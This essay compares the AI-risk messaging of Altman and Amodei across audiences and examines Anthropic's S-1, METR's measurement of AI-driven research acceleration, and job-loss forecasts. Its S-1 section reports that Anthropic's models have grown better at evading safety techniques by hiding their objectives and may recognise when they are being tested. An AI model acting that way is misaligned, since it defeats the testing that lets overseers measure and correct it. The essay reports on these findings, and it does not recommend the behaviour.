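Suppose that the tone of a remark, from calm to alarmed, is the sum of the effects of its audience, date and topic. If two remarks are made in the same weeks on the same topic, the difference in their tone is due to the audience. If two remarks on the same topic are made to similar audiences a year apart, the difference is due to the date. But audience and topic usually change together, so their effects are hard to separate. For example, a central banker asks about banks and jobs, while a comedian asks what will happen to humanity.

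Nobody appears to have published a systematic content analysis that scores these executives' remarks by audience, date and topic. Critics and defenders both argue from collections of quotations. The table below is another such collection, and the judgement in its last column applies only to the quoted remark, not to the whole appearance.

| Date | Speaker | Listeners | What he stressed | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
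| Early 2023 | Altman | Podcast on venture capital | The bad case is "lights out for all of us" | Warning |
| May 2023 | Altman | Senate subcommittee | AI could go "quite wrong"; license the most capable models | Warning |
| July 2023 | Amodei | Senate subcommittee | Within two to three years AI could help many more people carry out biological attacks | Warning |
| October 2023 | Amodei | Podcast | A 10% to 25% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe | Warning |
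| November 2023 | Altman | Interview | He doesn't think everyone will go extinct | Reassuring |
| October 2024 | Amodei | Readers of his essay | How much good AI could do | Reassuring |
| May 2025 | Altman | Senate committee | Compulsory approval before release would be disastrous | Reassuring |
| June 2025 | Altman | Readers of his blog | Life will probably feel manageable, though classes of jobs will go | Reassuring |
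| Mid-2025 | Amodei | Journalists | AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs | Warning |
| July 2025 | Altman | Federal Reserve conference | Some categories of job will vanish; faked voices will bring a wave of fraud | Warning |
| July 2025 | Altman | Comedian's podcast | "No one knows what happens next" | Mixed |
| July 2026 | Altman | Podcast | The singularity has begun and will be "hugely positive" | Reassuring |
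| September 2026 | Amodei | Readers of his essay | The industry must slow down | Warning |
| September 2026 | Altman | X, then the UN Security Council | People could lose control of the future to AI | Warning |
| October 2026 | Altman | OpenAI employees | Three proposals for developing AI safely, one of them ending in dominance by a single firm | Warning |
| October 2026 | Altman | Business magazine | OpenAI's flagship model is no threat to humanity's existence | Reassuring |
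| Late October 2026 | Altman | Podcast with a technology founder | The case against a single superintelligence | Mixed |
| 26 October 2026 | Amodei and co-founders | Investors, in the S-1 | Great benefits and four kinds of risk | Mixed |
| 19 November 2026 | Amodei | Investors, on listing day | Severe hazards, and a century of medical progress in a decade | Mixed |
| November 2026 | Altman | Business conference | A gradual handover of control to AI is a "terrible idea" | Warning |
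| 30 November 2026 | Altman | X and OpenAI's website | Limits on how smart superintelligence may get relative to people | Warning |
| 30 November 2026 | Amodei | Readers of his essay | A law against full self-improvement | Warning |

Topic explains Altman's statements in the summer of 2025 better than audience does. Within about six weeks he told his blog's readers that life would feel manageable, told bankers and regulators that some kinds of work would disappear, and told a comedian that nobody knew what came next. Under the reassurance theory, the general public should hear the calm version, but the comedian's listeners were as close to the general public as Altman gets. The differences fit the topics better, since bank regulators care about fraud and comedians ask their guests about the meaning of life. The blog essay is the exception because Altman wasn't answering anyone's questions.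 He chose its subject, its title and the order of its points, so it is the best guide to what he wanted people to take away that summer.

The theory that lawmakers hear the strongest warnings fits the 2023 evidence poorly. Altman gave senators a milder warning than he had given a podcast audience earlier that year. Amodei warned the senators in grim and specific terms about biological weapons, but he did not give his estimate of the odds until a podcast three months later.

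Altman's remarks between September and November 2026 come closest to a controlled comparison of what one leader tells different audiences. On 14 September he warned on X about loss of control and concentrated power, and The Free Press Journal says he reportedly repeated the warning about human control at the UN Security Council. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that in October he described three proposals for safe development to his employees, one of which ends with a single firm that "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run AI. Parekh's *OpenAI’s ‘Trillion AIs’ Future, as Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) reports that at the end of October he argued against a single superintelligence on a podcast hosted by John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Diplomats, staff, businesspeople and X users all heard about who or what would end up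 in control. Judging by the one report of the staff meeting, employees heard nothing much darker than the public did.

The only calm remark in those weeks was the one to Fortune that OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was not an existential threat. It answered a question about one existing product and did not address superintelligence, which fits the idea that tone depends on the topic.

This is what we would expect if Altman had changed his mind, except for the timing. He changed his emphasis in mid-September, two days after Amodei's essay, rather than in July, when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. By then the public mood had changed too. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported on 10 September that existential fears about AI had broken "containment" after an Anthropic researcher quit, warning that the laboratories were gambling with people's lives.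 A leader who follows public opinion would also change his message everywhere at once. So the consistency of Altman's message across audiences counts against the claim that he tailors it to each one, but it doesn't show that the evidence persuaded him. He seemed aware that the change was odd. NDTV Profit quotes him as writing on 30 November that limits were "not a natural position for me to be excited about".

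Amodei told Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) that he had wanted to state his views "more forcefully, more publicly" as powerful systems came closer. On this account, his beliefs stayed much the same but became urgent as the technology advanced. His record fits this fairly well, since he gave similar odds of disaster on a podcast in 2023 and at a conference in 2025. The exception is his hopeful 2024 essay, which he has explained.

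A table like this cannot show what the speakers intended. Journalists also choose which remarks to report, and a frightening sentence spreads more widely than the calmer remarks around it. Private meetings with officials, large customers and investors, where tailoring a message would be easiest and most useful, leave almost no public record.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's S-1 helps with part of this problem, because investors are an audience with money at stake and the law punishes a company for misleading them. The company made the document public on 26 October 2026. Of its 335 pages, 93 list risks, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, which compares this with 38 pages out of more than 250 in the filing of the rocket and AI company SpaceX. That makes about 28% for Anthropic and at most 15% for SpaceX. Chakravorti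 (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, gives the share by words as about 30% of 240,000. (Page totals differ a little from one outlet to another, and some counts are above 400, presumably because people count different parts of the file.)

Anthropic warns in its S-1 filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse or weaponise it or let it act with too much autonomy. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, points to an unusual admission that this concern exists "within our organization". According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, the same sentence also mentions outside researchers, regulators, policymakers and others in the industry. Anthropic is therefore reporting that people have raised the concern, not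 stating that it agrees.

In other, more specific passages, Anthropic writes that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic also told investors, in a draft that Reuters saw in September, that a model may know when it is being tested, and called this a "significant limitation" on safety testing. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that AI could copy its own flaws into later models it helps to build, and that Anthropic thinks such flaws would be hard to detect or fix.

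*Anthropic’s IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it may not identify a significant acceleration in its own development "until after it has occurred". If the people doing the research could miss the moment it speeds up, then everyone else's sense that the transition is gradual is very weak evidence about its pace.

The prospectus opens with a letter from Anthropic's seven founders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. They write that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good", and that they founded the company largely to help the world get the benefits and avoid the dangers. The risks they name are misuse, loss of control, abuse by authoritarian governments, and economic disruption. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026) reports a complaint from Alex Randall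 of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit critical of the technology industry, that the founders raise the prospect of AI surveillance states without explaining it. The founders answer that danger with one sentence about working with free societies, and a page earlier they describe their sales to governments.

Anthropic writes that the economic disruption may be "similar to what has happened with previous technologies but greater in magnitude", according to Hindustan Times, and commits $200 million to studying such changes with governments. The passage contains no figures for job losses and no hint of what Amodei forecasts for entry-level office jobs.

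### Why a prospectus warns so much

Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list a wide range of risks before going public. Three pieces of American law explain why.

Item 105 of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares speculative or risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if the registration document misstated a material fact or left out one that it needed to avoid being misleading. Investors don't have to prove intent to deceive, and the company has hardly any defence. The chief executive must sign the document and is personally liable unless he can show that he took reasonable care. Amodei therefore has more to lose from a false sentence in the S-1 than from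 one in an essay.

The third law is a safe harbour that has, since 1995, protected listed companies from private lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, as long as they attached meaningful warnings. Congress excluded initial public offerings, so a company going public must rely on an older doctrine, under which courts may excuse a failed forecast if specific warnings accompanied it. Such a company therefore has good reason to include many warnings and leave out numerical predictions.

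Rough arithmetic shows how strong the incentive to include a warning is. Let p be the chance that leaving it out leads to a successful lawsuit, L the damages, and c what the warning costs the company in lost demand for its shares. The company should include the warning whenever p × L is greater than c. Investors can't recover more than the offering price under Section 11, and Anthropic sold $81.3 billion of shares, so L could be as high as $81.3 billion. At that maximum, even a p of one in a million makes p × L $81,300. One more sentence probably costs the company less than that, because few investors read the section to the end.

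This arithmetic explains the warnings about lawsuits, outages and misuse, but not a warning about extinction, since nobody would be left to sue. The State of AI, a commentary published before the filing, predicted that the lawyers would recast catastrophe as regulatory exposure, reputational harm and liability. They did so in part. Mint quotes Anthropic warning that its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures and that this "could adversely affect our business", but the filing also kept the word "existential".

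Amodei's earlier warnings probably help explain why the S-1 mentions catastrophe. Because he had publicly given odds for one, leaving the subject out would have created obvious grounds for a lawsuit after any serious accident. As Chakravorti points out, Anthropic also warns investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". The S-1 therefore partly repeats Amodei's essays, and its mention of catastrophe can't count as separate evidence that he believes what he wrote in them.

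For the same reason, the length of the risk section is weak evidence of how worried the company is. Its statements of fact are better evidence, because the signatories could be liable if they were false. Anthropic's lawyers could have written only that risks "may" exist, but the section also states that people inside the company have raised them and that the models have already become better at hiding their objectives.

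Chakravorti instead complains that Anthropic counts harms only where they might cost its shareholders money. He maintains a register of 103 AI risks, drawn from court cases, investigations and reports. He finds that the prospectus mentions over-reliance on AI once, in passing, and doesn't mention the loss of human skills at all. Both harms matter for a gradual transition because they build up slowly and are hard to sue over.

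### The same matters in the essays and in the prospectus

Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's S-1 warned too little. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* he writes that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem, and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He and the reporters who found the filing alarming are comparing it with different things. Its warnings are extraordinary next to those in SpaceX's prospectus but tame next to those in *The Adolescence of Technology*, and the second comparison is the one that matters for whether Anthropic tailors its message to its audience.

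Investors also read a less cautious account of Anthropic's plans than the public did. In September 2026 Amodei wrote an essay whose title says that "we" must slow down, meaning the industry. In the draft prospectus that Reuters saw that month, Anthropic told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models was necessary to stay competitive. The two statements are consistent if Amodei wants everyone to slow down but won't do it alone, which is how Mowshowitz reads the company's position. He notes that Anthropic will on its own accept outside evaluators in its offices, but regards the rest of the September plan as pointless unless the whole industry joins in.

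Anthropic described one decision in two ways. Among the risks in its S-1, it disclosed that it had recently delayed training a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect it from theft, and it warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Amodei presented a delay of at least six weeks as a step that he hoped would be useful to others. Tech Trenches, which noticed the two accounts, summarised them as "Same fact, two audiences". Both descriptions are true, and a delay can hurt shareholders while benefiting everyone else. This is the clearest example of selective emphasis in the record, though a mild one.

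The apparent conflict over self-improvement is more serious. According to Mowshowitz, the core business plan in Anthropic's October S-1 is "closing the loop", which he equates with recursive self-improvement, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't get there. Five weeks later, in November, Amodei called full self-improvement dangerous and asked Congress to forbid it. If "closing the loop" means AI doing more and more of the research under human supervision, the two statements are compatible, and a law that stopped every company short of full self-improvement would remove the fear of losing to rivals. If it means taking people out of the loop altogether, Amodei asked Congress to forbid what Anthropic had told investors it needed to do.

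When Amodei spoke to investors in person, he told them about the dangers of AI as well as the benefits. Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety* reports that on the day of the listing he told them "the most difficult safety work lies ahead of us" and listed misuse, economic disruption and loss of control among the hazards. He also told them that AI could compress a century of medical progress into a decade. His readers have heard roughly the same message since 2024, though with the dangers and benefits further apart.

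## Whether AI research is already speeding itself up

Altman's argument that the transition will stay calm because it has been calm so far works only if AI's doubling time stays about the same. It therefore matters whether AI is already helping its makers build each new model sooner. How much it matters depends on whether the pace of development rises once or keeps rising.

Suppose one generation of progress takes a year at the old pace. If the pace doubles once, every later generation takes half a year. If the pace doubles with every generation, successive generations take 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year.

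| Pace | Intervals in years | Time for 4 generations | Time for 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 years | 10 years |
| Doubles once | 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 2.5 years | 5.5 years |
| Doubles every generation | 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | 1.9 years | Just under 2 years |

The shrinking would eventually hit limits. But a pace that doubles once and a pace that keeps doubling look identical for the first year and a half, so someone who has seen only one doubling can't yet tell which it is. Outsiders were in about that position with Anthropic in November 2026.

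### What Anthropic measured about itself

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code, not quality. Neither figure measures how fast the models improve, since a company could merge eight times as much code without finishing its next model any sooner.

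Anthropic has also repeatedly tested how much its Claude models could speed up code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the result depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so it does not mean that real training runs would go 52 times as fast.

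Claude did less well at choosing what to do next. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed its models the work up to that point, and had a separate Claude judge whether the model or the person had proposed the better next step. The judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model five months earlier. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

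In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so any bias they have towards work like their own would affect the result. The index also doesn't measure speed, because Claude could lead a project and finish it no sooner than a person would. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that the research might be almost fully automated by the end of that year. Mowshowitz cites this estimate approvingly in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The estimate assumes that the hardest parts of research will be automated as quickly as the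 easier ones were.

Anthropic does estimate the speed-up in its system cards, the technical documents that accompany its models. In the September card for Claude Opus 5.5, it found no sustained doubling of its pace, but according to Mowshowitz it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The estimate in the card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

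A doubling in the pace of progress matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats it as a threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic will count progress as "dramatically accelerated" when it is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, writes that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

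In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares that document with a private version seen by an outside evaluator. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said an overall speedup of more than two seemed plausible. An estimate just below two supports both wordings, so Anthropic didn't mislead anyone about the number. But the public version was firmer and calmer, which makes this a second mild case of selective emphasis, after the two accounts of the training delay.

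### What METR measured inside the company

The outside evaluator was METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and the use of AI. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* reports that METR accepts donations but takes no payment from the companies it examines, although they give it free use of their models. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that METR's work began well before Amodei promised embedded evaluators in September, and was separate from theirs.

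METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines scores on many tests into a single number. METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From this and other evidence, METR judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on "well-specified tasks" at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple was nearer 1.3 or 3.

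METR measured how fast Anthropic's models improve on tasks that a program or another model can grade. It did not measure progress on messy work or at other companies, or whether Anthropic's pace was still rising when the evaluators left.

A rule of thumb helps explain the 1.9 figure. Among the models METR has tested, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time doubled with each rise of about five points on Epoch's index. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reads the recent trend on METR's graph as 29 points a year. If the rule also holds for Anthropic's version of the index, task length now doubles about every two months. At the earlier rate of roughly 15 points a year, it would have doubled about every four months, which matches the doubling time that Anthropic reported in June.

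METR's estimate of 1.9 could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the scores are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR says the figure may fall because Anthropic understated its earlier progress or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models are. If Anthropic understated its earlier progress, 1.9 is too high. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison.

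Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended this by arguing that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That's a reasonable worry for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but the secrecy also protects a commercial advantage. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than they would if the data were published, and METR's own staff disagreed on some points about how to interpret the evidence.

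METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's threshold. METR concluded that the public version of the report "overall understates" the acceleration (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the unredacted text, thinks Anthropic has now clearly crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

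The speed-up is also hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz grants that someone who looked only at released models could see one jump when Mythos arrived and little change of pace otherwise. Much of the evidence for a lasting change comes from three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The public therefore judges the pace of AI by weaker models than those already in use at the lab.

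### How much of it is due to AI

A company can speed up for many reasons, and only some of them compound. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. If Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times its old pace, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

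Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in May before METR's work, considered other explanations for the jump at Mythos. Anthropic had been behind on Epoch's index and might have caught up. Mythos also cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, so Anthropic might have increased training compute by an unusually large amount in one go, which would bring forward progress that it couldn't repeat. dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits the graph quite well. On that reading, Anthropic did speed up, but by less than a single line through all the points suggests.

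According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but left open how much AI contributed. Their finding and METR's may both be right, because METR confidently ruled out only growth in training compute, and money also buys staff, data and computing for experiments. Rodriguez adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but, on METR's account, can't explain why it has lasted. Most of the reasoning for this is redacted.

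Employees themselves estimate larger speedups. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. In informal polls in October, staff using the best internal model estimated about 12 times as much. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no".

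Even if the 12 is right, it is compatible with a company that goes only twice as fast. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall speed-up S when a share p of the work goes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With s = 12, S is 2 when p is about 55%. Making that 55% instantaneous would raise S only to 2.2, because people would still need the same time for everything else. This problem has already come up at Anthropic, where engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, so Claude now reviews code too. Whether the pace keeps rising therefore depends mostly on whether AI takes over the remaining 45%, which includes deciding what is worth doing.

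Cotra reasons in the opposite direction, from the company's pace to the individual researcher. Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more computing. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace, and she allows for 2 to 3. She then assumes that finding better methods depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing for experiments, so the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Labour must therefore increase 4 to 9 times. Because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, researchers need still more help to keep up the new pace, so she settles on roughly tenfold.

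That is close to the 12 that employees reported, and Cotra finds the match striking. It deserves little weight, since one number comes from loosely worded polls and the other from round assumptions, and she says that much more or much less than tenfold is plausible. Her point about easier ideas matters more, because if she is right, even a pace that stayed doubled would mean that AI's help was growing every month.

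### The sceptics' evidence

Ramez Naam, a technologist and author, thinks the benchmarks behind these estimates exaggerate what AI can do. In September 2026 he judged that OpenAI's own figures on real research tasks had stayed flat from January to July. After OpenAI published a longer series in November, he estimated that its models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes. Google's figure was about nine minutes. In METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview had reached the same success rate on four-hour tasks.

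Naam calculates that estimates based on Epoch's index are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Part of the gap arises because METR times a generally skilled programmer, while an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times as fast. Naam attributes most of the remaining factor of three or four to the difference between tidy test problems and real work.

A fixed gap between benchmarks and real work would only postpone what the benchmarks predict, as a fixed delay in adoption would. If task length doubles every four months, a 33-fold gap amounts to a delay of about 20 months. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. Between June and October, the length of the real tasks AI could handle at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. If that is typical, benchmarks, including those behind METR's figure of 1.9, overstate how fast AI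 is improving as well as how long a task it can handle.

Naam's evidence has weaknesses too. Researchers may give an AI vaguer and harder tasks as it improves, which would hold down its success rate even as it became more useful. Naam adjusts for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, but he can't fully correct for this change in tasks. He also measures how long AI can work alone, whereas Anthropic's staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assisting people. An assistant that reliably finishes 16-minute jobs could save a researcher hours a day. Finally, he relies on data from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, so he and METR mostly describe different companies.

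A paper by Cunningham and co-authors, also from September 2026, addresses the feedback more directly. They estimated that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet self-sustaining. This can be true even while AI doubles the pace. Let g₀ be the pace that growth in staff and computing would produce without help from AI, and suppose that each unit of progress yields a further fraction f of a unit by improving that help. The total pace g then satisfies

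g = g₀ + f × g, so g = g₀ / (1 − f).

If f is one half, the pace is twice g₀ and stays there. This is a real feedback loop, but it would die away if staff and computing stopped growing, and it becomes self-sustaining only when f reaches 1. METR's finding therefore doesn't contradict the estimate by Cunningham and co-authors. If AI took over more of the research, f would rise, and the pace would be four times g₀ at three quarters and ten times g₀ at nine tenths. METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

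### Results that would count against each view

Repeating the measurement a year later would show whether the pace doubled once or keeps rising. If Anthropic's index keeps climbing at 29 points a year, it will rise by about 29 points between October 2026 and October 2027. If the pace doubles again halfway through, it will rise by about 43. A result near 43, without faster growth in staff or computing, would be strong evidence against a steady exponential, and so against Altman's use of the past as a guide. Naam's series is a separate test. If the length of the real tasks AI can handle at OpenAI and Google begins to double every few months, his objection to the benchmarks will be much weaker.

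A result near 29 would count against the view that AI is speeding up AI research more with each generation. A return to the old figure of about 15 would count against it more strongly, and would suggest that the 2026 gain was a one-off from Mythos or from catching up. It would also count against this view if the 1.4 from all developers' models fell back to 1 as more models arrived.

The Straits Times reports that, on top of the training delay, Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help build later ones. This will make the company's next figures harder to interpret, because a slowdown in 2027 could reflect caution as easily as a weak feedback loop. Figures from companies that don't wait would be clearer, provided those companies let outsiders check them.

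Even a result near 43 wouldn't refute Altman's claim about how life will feel. Anthropic expects that, if AI came to improve itself without people, bottlenecks would still determine how fast most people feel the world changing. More intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades, or bring an election forward. But voters and governments would have less time to respond to each new model than to the one before.

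## The forecasts of white-collar job losses and the data so far

Most people will feel the effects of faster AI research mainly through their jobs, and Amodei has given the most exact forecast of job losses. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, published on 28 May 2025, he said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Counted from publication, that window opened in May 2026 and closes in May 2030.

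Amodei said "could" and gave no probability. He didn't define an entry-level job, though the article mentions technology, finance, law and consulting. In one scenario he described, cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year and 20% of people have no work. That would be mass unemployment during a boom, unlike a recession, when output and jobs fall together.

He said he gave the forecast because companies like his have a duty to be honest about what is coming and most people were unaware of it. He had spent that day on stage promoting his new models' ability to do such work. He acknowledged the contradiction but thought the warning would leave workers slightly better off. He also suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of what an AI company earns each time someone uses its model, and pointed out that this was against his own interest.

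Some of his staff made bolder forecasts. In June, Fortune (2025) quoted an Anthropic researcher who thought the automation of white-collar work was "very likely" within two years and close to certain within five. He believed existing algorithms were good enough if developers had the right data.

Altman has been predicting job losses for longer than Amodei, but less precisely. Garicano's *Take the 'messy' job. It will pay off* quotes his 2023 remark that "jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop." In 2025 Altman predicted that whole classes of jobs would go, but he didn't name the jobs or give a year.

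### How Amodei's forecast changed

Kahn reported that Amodei repeated the 50% figure in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology* and at the World Economic Forum in Davos, again giving a window of one to five years. If he was counting from January, the end of that window moved to January 2031. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* that Amodei also called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that would displace people from lower skill levels upward and might leave a lasting underclass.

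In May, Amodei sounded more hopeful. On a New York stage with Jamie Dimon, who runs the bank JPMorgan Chase, he invoked the Jevons paradox, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal, because they found more uses for cheaper power. Amodei argued that if AI automates 90% of a job, people do the other 10%, which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive.

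Whether they all keep their jobs depends on how much more customers buy. Suppose labour is the only cost and firms pass on all the savings, so that a tenfold rise in productivity cuts the price to a tenth. Let ε be the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If ε stays constant, customers buy 10^ε times as much, and employment changes by a factor of

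10^ε / 10 = 10^(ε − 1).

If the elasticity of demand (ε) is 1, employment stays the same. At 1.5 it roughly triples, and at 0.5 it falls by about two thirds. Employment of lawyers might grow if many people who can't afford legal advice today would buy it at a lower price. Employment of payroll clerks probably wouldn't, because a company needs its payroll done once a month however cheap the work becomes.

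Amodei himself added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and that a system under unusual strain may behave strangely. New demand takes time to appear, and a clerk who loses her job this year can't wait ten years for it.

By June, Amodei was again warning of "a decent possibility" that AI would cause "significant enduring job loss" despite everyone's efforts, perhaps as an intrinsic result of how broadly the technology copies human thinking. He added in a footnote that the pace of AI may overwhelm the usual ways in which economies adapt, including the Jevons paradox. He denied trying to be a "prophet of doom" and said he wanted governments and companies to have the best chance to respond. He suggested tax incentives for employers who keep their staff, wage insurance that makes up the difference when people have to take lower-paid jobs, and long-term income support if the losses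 turn out to be large and permanent.

The June essay gives no percentage or deadline. Amodei hasn't withdrawn his May 2025 figures, but the essay's forecast of "significant" job losses is much harder to refute than his earlier forecast of "half".

### How fast 10% or 20% would be

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 7.8 million unemployed people in November 2025, or 4.6% of a US labour force of about 170 million. Unemployment of 10% would mean 17 million people out of work, and 20% would mean 34 million, compared with about 7 million now.

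The low end of Amodei's range, a rise in unemployment from 4% to 10% over five years, is 1.2 points a year, or about 2 million more unemployed people each year. The high end, a rise to 20%, is 3.2 points a year, or more than 5 million people. In the recession around the financial crisis, US unemployment rose from 5% in December 2007 to 10% in October 2009, or about 2.7 points a year. The low end is less than half as fast as that but lasts nearly three times as long, and someone with a secure job might well experience it as gradual. Hardly anyone would call the high end gradual, because it is faster than the recession and continues for five years.

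Those averages assume a steady rise, but Amodei expects AI to improve exponentially. The table compares a steady rise with one in which unemployment caused by AI doubles every year. Both start from 4% and end in May 2030.

| Path | Oct 2026 | May 2027 | May 2028 | May 2029 | May 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line to 10% | 5.7% | 6.4% | 7.6% | 8.8% | 10% |
| Doubling yearly to 10% | 4.5% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 7.0% | 10% |
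| Straight line to 20% | 8.5% | 10.4% | 13.6% | 16.8% | 20% |
| Doubling yearly to 20% | 5.3% | 6.0% | 8.0% | 12.0% | 20% |

On the doubling path to 10%, unemployment stays below 6% for three years and rises by three percentage points in the last year, slightly faster than in 2007–09. Even a rise to Amodei's lowest figure could therefore feel gentle until 2029 and like a severe recession after that.

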